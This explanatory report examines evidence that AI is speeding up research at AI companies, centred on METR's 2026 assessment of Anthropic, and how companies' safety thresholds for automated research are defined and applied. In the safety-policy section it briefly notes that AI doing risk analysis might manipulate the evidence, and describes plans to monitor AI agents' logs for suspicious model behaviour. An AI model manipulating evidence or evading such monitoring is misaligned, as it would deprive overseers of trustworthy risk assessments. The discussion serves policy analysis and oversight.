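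METR thinks both estimates are too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR asked said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.)

Leaving out even a few tasks can make the measured time saving much too low. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four tasks out of five and 80% on the fifth. If developers leave out the tasks with the 80% saving, the measured saving is 10%, when the true figure is 24%. Some developers also worked on other things while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

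METR believes that by early 2026 AI was speeding developers up, but can't say by how much. Trials like these also get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Most of the evidence from inside AI companies therefore comes from other sources, such as counts of code and surveys of staff.

### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years.

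Neither figure measures research speed. In the share of code that AI writes, a thousand lines of routine tests carry a hundred times the weight of ten lines that took someone a week to work out. More code also isn't always better code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff more directly about productivity, and their median answer is the source of the fourfold labour uplift in earlier calculations. The company's previous surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each, and METR's May review found that they provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

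Measuring only speed can overstate how much AI increases useful work. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. That is about 40 times as fast, but nobody would have spent a week on this dashboard, so the gain in useful work is much smaller. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

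If Anthropic's staff meant speed when they reported a fourfold gain, and the same proportions apply to them, they would have produced 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. Even this range could be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

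### What the extra code implies

In METR's July note, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version,

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as high.

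This answer depends little on how easily coding substitutes for other work, because researchers can choose how to spend their time. The table shows three cases, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
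| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 3) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which leaves them much more time for other work. In the bottom row, they spend nearly all their time coding because it is so productive, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the extra code.

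Kwa's calculation also bears on Amdahl's law. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code researchers write. An eightfold increase in code means either that researchers have changed how they work, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected of a company with a superhuman coder (SC), or that much of the new code has little value.

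Some of the eightfold increase in code probably isn't real. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the real increase is only about 4.4-fold. Kwa also considered a model in which AI helps less with the most important code. With both adjustments, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs of little use, partly because it has become easy and fun. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had no value, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold and the uplift to about 1.6.

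Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed with the analysis. That estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said in April, that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, even the unadjusted figure of 2.8 would make research only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic much more closely between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR free AI use but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR had no access to the unreleased models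 and didn't ask to try them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At the newer rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tests, because spreading out the hard ones makes gains on them look bigger. Under different assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

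When METR included other companies' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison could be unfair to its newer models. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 would change most of the conclusions that can be drawn from the report.

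METR had other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear goals. The team added that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Readers can't judge how much weight the other evidence deserves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR reports that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

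Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The difference between 1.97 and two would hardly matter for research, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two.

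### Why did progress speed up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026, with a guess of about 80%. By that guess, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the figure of 1.9. Adding 0.7 to 1 gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

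Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and could now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was only a return to normal.

In informal Slack emoji polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If speed overstates value as much as it did in METR's survey of technical workers, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean roughly a six- to eight-fold gain in value.

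METR also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the following year.

### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

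Cotra estimated a tenfold labour uplift, several times Kwa's July figure, starting from METR's finding that overall progress had doubled. Suppose Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year, half from better software and half from larger training runs. Overall progress is now 200 units, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so training runs still supply 50. Software must supply the other 150, three times as much as before. If software originally supplied two-thirds of progress, its contribution would have grown 2.5 times, from 67 units to 167. Cotra widened the range to between two and three times because AI might not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

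Squaring the two- to threefold gain in software progress gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9, if labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. The result is very sensitive to the first assumption. With the other exponents that Greenblatt considers plausible, the same gain could require a labour uplift as low as 3 or as high as 39.

Faster research also uses up ideas faster. Leaving compute aside, suppose a company's research staff doubled every year, just enough to keep software improving at a steady rate. If software now improves twice as fast, research gets as much harder in six months as it used to in a year, so research labour must double every six months, or quadruple in a year. Hiring still only doubles it, so the uplift from AI must double every year to maintain the new pace. Progress at Anthropic had already been fast for several months,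 so Cotra raised the estimate of today's uplift to perhaps a factor of ten.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls. The agreement is less impressive because the polls are weak and the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other companies' models, the same steps give software progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and a labour uplift of about 3 times before the adjustment for harder ideas. That is near Kwa's estimate from the code figures.

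Cotra then extrapolates from the assumption that the acceleration compounds and reaches superintelligence within a year, but calls this simple extrapolation naive. It requires the feedback loop to keep getting stronger as discoveries get harder, and the estimates of research returns leave it uncertain whether that would happen.

However, forecasts can be almost as early without compounding. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and got a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by late 2027. When they extrapolated from staff reports of labour uplift instead, they got mid-2028. Someone who thinks progress has become faster but will stay at its new speed could therefore expect AI to replace human researchers within two years.

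### How much of it was chips?

In a reply to METR, Tadepalli argued that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in Anthropic's research compute. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has reason to buy more.

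Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the reply, explains the calculation. If AI multiplies research labour by some factor and the price of compute stays the same, Anthropic should multiply its experiment compute by the same factor. By Greenblatt's rule, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applied this split to the 80% that METR had credited to AI, which leaves 44% for AI, 36% for research compute, and the original 20% that comes from neither.

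Comments from Anthropic staff to METR fit this account. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked, which takes less coding but more compute. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", so fully automating coding would apparently change very little for that researcher.

Tadepalli's calculation depends on Anthropic getting more research compute without paying much more for each chip. Tadepalli accepts that this is doubtful, because the company would have to outbid others for chips or take them away from training and customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as costly, AI would deserve as much as 80% of the credit. In that case, a fourfold labour uplift would justify only about 1.5 times as much research compute, instead of four times. Tadepalli thinks that such a steep rise in cost is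 unlikely, and that such a slow response would be a surprising mistake for a company that constantly reviews how it uses its chips.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for what it did would be better evidence. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute and gives a first snapshot. Compute figures over time that separated experiments from training and covered the period before October 2025 would do much to settle the question.

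Tadepalli's point also undermines the tenfold labour estimate, because Cotra's calculation assumes that labour alone produced the faster progress. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, a twofold or threefold labour uplift would be enough to speed up software progress by the same factor, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic wouldn't have wanted the extra chips without AI, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But a company that couldn't get the chips would have had only AI's direct effect, which would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, given METR's figure of 1.9 and Tadepalli's share of 44%. This smaller number is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed.

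### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is making research faster, the public record should contain more discoveries. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect data on this from as many fields as they could find. METR concluded, as quoted by Human Progress, that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematics somewhat, but that the discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically.

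Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with surveys and benchmarks, since it doesn't depend on what people believe about AI or whether a task has a good test. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists another advantage, which is that such counts include discoveries by people using AI as well as by AI alone. In 2026 people reported security flaws much faster than in 2025, both across many projects and in individual ones such as the web browser Firefox.

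Optimisations are the most relevant of the three to AI research, which consists largely of getting more capability from the same computing power, so the lack of a sharp rise there is some evidence against a large speed-up. But AI companies have good reasons to keep their best optimisations secret, and METR included only public ones. The mathematics finding is probably out of date, because it predates OpenAI's large release of AI-generated results in October.

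AI's effect may depend on the kind of work, which would help explain the differences between fields. Running a program is usually a quick way to confirm a security flaw, and old software contains many flaws that nobody has looked for. Improvements to an algorithm that people have worked on for years may be much harder to find. Sharp acceleration in one kind of computer work therefore doesn't show that AI research has accelerated equally.

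### What forecasters had expected

METR's estimate was well above most recent forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were getting a fourfold labour uplift, and wrote for Redwood Research that he would radically shorten his timelines if they were. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4% under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model.

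METR's report did not surprise everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. In July, Kwa had guessed that AI might double the pace of research within about a year.

How wrong the lower forecasts were depends on the dispute about chips. Greenblatt's range was much too low if AI by itself made progress 1.7 times as fast, but only slightly too low if the figure is 1.4. METR's lower bound for overall progress is 1.3, which would fall within his range even if AI caused all of the speedup.

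When METR introduced its earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, it suggested that in under a decade AI might match human researchers at projects lasting months. It linked possible dramatic acceleration to the automation of AI research. But METR later reported that progress had doubled while AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training.

### A speed-up before full automation

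The evidence from Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that AI adds little until it can do all of a company's coding. Under that view, AI would make software progress about 1.1 times as fast until a superhuman coder arrives, and then suddenly five times as fast. If METR is roughly right, AI had already made software progress at least twice as fast when no AI was close to meeting the speed requirement in the definition of a superhuman coder. Even with Tadepalli's smaller estimate of AI's share, progress would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

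It is less clear how smoothly this happened. Kwa's note includes quarterly figures for code per contributor, which rose most around the time Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying Kwa's simplest formula and then Greenblatt's rule.

| Quarter | Code per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
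|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Code output more than doubled between the first two quarters, but research would have become only about 26% faster, so a large jump in code output can produce a much smaller one in research speed. The table doesn't correct for wordy or useless code, so the true research speedups are probably lower. Quarterly averages also can't show whether the change took one week or three months.

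METR's main estimate can't show this either, because it compares average rates before and after October 2025. A sudden rise to 1.9 times the old rate would give the same result as a steady climb from the old rate to 2.8 times it over the year. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because after a sudden rise progress would have stayed at the same fast rate for a year, whereas after a steady climb it would already be almost 50% faster than METR's headline figure and still speeding up.

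Other evidence favours a gradual curve. METR thought that AI's share of the acceleration had grown since late 2025, and staff estimates of their own speedup rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October, though the two polls used different methods. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. AI's addition to the normal pace would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would have been adding less than 0.1 at the beginning of the year, so a gradual process could easily have looked like a sudden break to anyone who checked only once a year.

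Nearly all of this detail comes from one company, but combined figures for several companies can mislead too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the total revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic making up more of the total, though Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year all along. An industry-wide index of AI research could bend upwards for the same reason, even if no company had sped up.

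The measurements also end before the point when a surge would be most likely. Anthropic has published a graph showing how the shares of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation have changed over time. When Lifland and colleagues extended that trend, it reached an SAR only in late 2027. If the last few per cent of coding matter more than everything before them, the effect would appear only when AI does nearly all the coding. One reason to doubt that they matter this much is that a researcher who is already waiting for ideas and compute, rather than code, would gain little from faster coding.

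## Fixed thresholds in safety policies

A speed limit is useful even though nothing special happens to a car at 70 miles an hour. Similarly, an AI company could promise to take specific precautions once research automation reaches a set level, even if superhuman coding is only one point on a gradual curve. The threshold has to come early enough to leave time for the precautions, and people have to be able to tell when a company crosses it.

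AISI warns that automated AI research could bring forward AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop and test safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, justifies a threshold for AI research on similar grounds, saying that fast enough progress in AI could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. Anthropic adds that AI might by then be doing much of the analysis behind its own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

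### How much warning each curve gives

Suppose a company needs six months to secure its models against theft by a hostile state, and wants to finish before AI doubles the pace of progress. The table shows how fast progress would be, relative to progress without AI, at various times before that point. In the second column, the part that AI adds doubles every 3.3 months, as in one version of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

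| Time before AI doubles the pace | AI's contribution doubles every 3.3 months | AI's contribution doubles every year | Sudden step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.08 | 1.50 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.1 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the slow curve, the company has plenty of early signs but no obvious moment to act, and waiting another month always looks fairly harmless. On the fast curve, it has to start when progress is only 1.28 times as fast and reasonable people could still doubt that AI is speeding it up at all.

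If AI progress accelerates in a sudden step, the pace of research gives no warning beforehand, so the company could prepare in time only by watching for whatever causes the step. If superhuman coding were the cause, it would be a very useful milestone for safety policy, because forecasts of its arrival would give everyone a date to prepare for. The evidence from Anthropic makes such a step less likely, but it isn't yet enough to tell the fast curve from the slow one.

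### Where the companies draw their lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI-driven research, but none of them uses a superhuman coder (SC) as a threshold. Some thresholds describe what AI can do, while others describe its effect on the pace of progress. The table covers Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025.

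| Company | Threshold | Defined by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Capability |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
| OpenAI ("High") | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Effect on staff |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Capability |
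| OpenAI ("Critical") | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Effect |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |

A company can in principle test a model for a capability before relying on it, so Google DeepMind planned regular tests to give early warning. But no short test shows whether AI could replace a whole research staff. Anthropic accepts that it can't yet specify which evaluations would establish whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

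AI's effect on the pace of progress is closer to what people worry about, but it shows up late. OpenAI called its superhuman scientist criterion a leading indicator and its fivefold speed-up criterion a lagging one. The speed-up must last "several months". If that means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

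Anthropic's replacement threshold is close to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone but somewhat easier to reach, because the AI has to replace only Anthropic's existing staff and can cost more than they do. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, an AI that did the same work for $5 billion would meet the threshold.

### Acceleration before replacement

A company that watches only for full replacement could miss most of the acceleration. METR raised this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Its own later tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

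METR asked Anthropic for more leading indicators of progress and better staff surveys. Anthropic planned some changes to its report in response. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took these changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The later acceleration at Anthropic supports METR's objection because it happened while AI still needed human help with the central parts of model training. A test for full replacement would not have detected the acceleration.

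### What Anthropic means by double

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is meant to catch this kind of acceleration, but the company has had trouble defining it. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has reworded it four times. In March 2025 it separated AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher from AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The February 2026 version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

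These are very different standards. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that rate means two normal years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that takes a labour uplift of about 7.

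The July 2026 version has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would without significant AI help, and also twice as fast as the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally better productivity.
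- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The main change is the comparison with the best past rate. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that the pace of progress would halve without AI, but AI doubles it, so the overall pace doesn't change. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. It aims to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

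This makes sense if the only worry is runaway feedback. But AISI points out that the more of the research AI does, the more each generation of AI shapes the next. In the example, a company could depend on AI for half of its progress and hand over much of its research without crossing this threshold. It would cross the replacement threshold only once AI could do everything.

The burden of proof has also moved. In October 2024 Anthropic required a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Under the current policy, the threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic determines that it has been. Unclear evidence was therefore a reason for more precautions under the older rule, whereas the company can now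 continue without adding them.

### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes as a comparison with how fast research would move without AI. This is one of the policy's two comparisons, and a company crosses the threshold only if it reaches double on both, so falling short on one is enough to stay below it.

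Anthropic was less sure in its private report, where, according to Brinsa, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Because its own figure was 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. METR presumably meant the doubling threshold, since Anthropic's policy has no earlier threshold for AI research and only mentions that adding one might be sensible.

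Around the same time, Anthropic told potential investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have good legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a filing, so this isn't strong evidence that Anthropic expected to cross the threshold within weeks. Still, the statement was much more urgent than the one the public read in August.

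Cotra, who quoted the filing, went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The condition about causes is easy to meet because it requires only that automation plausibly plays a substantial role. Even Tadepalli, who thinks METR overstates AI's contribution, attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra expects AI to keep speeding up researchers as it improves, which would satisfy the condition about further acceleration, but estimates of the returns to research make this less certain.

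It is harder to say whether progress has doubled in the sense Anthropic requires. METR's estimate of 1.9 is relative to the average rate before October 2025, a period that may have included a slow stretch, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose the company's capability index rose by an average of 15.5 points a year during the earlier period, but by 18 points a year over the best three generations of models. Progress at 1.9 times the average would be 29.5 points a year, only 1.6 times the best rate.

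Other parts of the wording support Cotra's view. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so a steady acceleration could cross the threshold before the measured average reaches a factor of two. On the public evidence, one could reasonably say that the threshold has or has not been crossed, depending on the past period used for comparison and the weight given to expectations.

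### What crossing would change

Crossing the threshold would not automatically make Anthropic stop developing AI, because its obligations depend partly on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures and to delay until it does. If some competitors are close behind and lack strong safety measures, neither promise applies.

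Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry because, it argues, a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. At this threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious research on protecting models from the best-equipped attackers. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. A company should be able to argue that neither a state-backed attacker nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

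Crossing the threshold would also make outside review mandatory for any risk report with important redactions. Anthropic gave METR access before it was required to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and argues that it should next time.

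The dispute over 1.97 and two therefore matters more as a test of whether a company can apply such a threshold to itself than for what Anthropic must do. Anthropic writes the definition, holds the data and decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and crossing it could oblige the company to delay its products. No public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing, and the July change has a reasonable explanation. But a company that wanted to avoid crossing would have the same control over the definition, the data and the decision.

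### Tracking the curve instead

Companies could also publish regular measurements and let people watch the trend. AISI wrote its primer partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of research automation. Anthropic has proposed three measures and published a first snapshot of each:

- how much of its AI research and development AI does
- how well it can oversee what AI agents do on its systems, and intervene
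- how it divides its compute

Measuring the share of research that AI does would show whether a company is handing its work over to AI, even if the overall pace stays constant. Measuring oversight matters because the same acceleration is more dangerous in a company that can't check what its agents are doing. Compute figures would help settle disputes like the one between METR and Tadepalli.

Regular tracking is also less sensitive to measurement error. A threshold of 2 treats 1.97 and 2 differently, although METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish them. With a published trend, nobody has to decide whether the company has reached 2, and several uncertain measures that all rise together are more convincing than one estimate near the threshold.

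The disadvantage of tracking a trend is that it doesn't commit a company to any action. If the measured speed-up rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the company can carry on as before without breaking a promise. A fixed threshold forces the company to decide what it will do before it has a valuable model waiting for release. Outsiders can then hold the company to that decision, provided the definition of the threshold doesn't change.

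Companies can distort either kind of measure. With a fixed threshold, a company close to the line has the most to gain from a small change in method that keeps it below, such as choosing a faster past period for comparison. Publishing a trend removes that incentive, but the company still chooses how to count. If AI does a thousand routine monitoring jobs and people make ten important decisions, AI has done 99% of the tasks but perhaps very little of the important work. Companies can also have an incentive to exaggerate, since one that sells AI agents may want its own research to look highly automated.

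Outside checking would help with both, but only if the checkers can explain what they found. Anthropic's reason for its redactions, as quoted by METR, is that the information could help other AI developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence without giving it to competitors. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures similar to its own three.

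### Earlier lines

Neither approach works if the information arrives too late. METR's review came out 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered. If AI's contribution doubles every 3.3 months, it would have more than doubled in that time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At that rate of doubling, a company's speed-up could rise from 1.28 to 2 in a six-month gap between reports. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only when the company reaches that conclusion.

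Anthropic has suggested earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions, which would combine some advantages of fixed thresholds and of tracking the speed-up. A company could publish the speed-up every month and attach different precautions to different values. Keeping complete logs of AI agents' work costs fairly little, so a company could start early and lose little if the acceleration faded. Pausing development would cost far more and need stronger evidence. Precautions that take a long time to prepare would also need early thresholds, even if they are expensive.

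The evidence required could differ too. It makes sense for a company to wait until it is sure it has crossed a line before pausing, but six months of security work has to begin before anyone can be sure. On the fast curve, that work has to start when the speed-up is about 1.3, which is also the low end of what METR thought possible for Anthropic in October. So if AI is the main cause and the fast curve is right, the work should already have begun.
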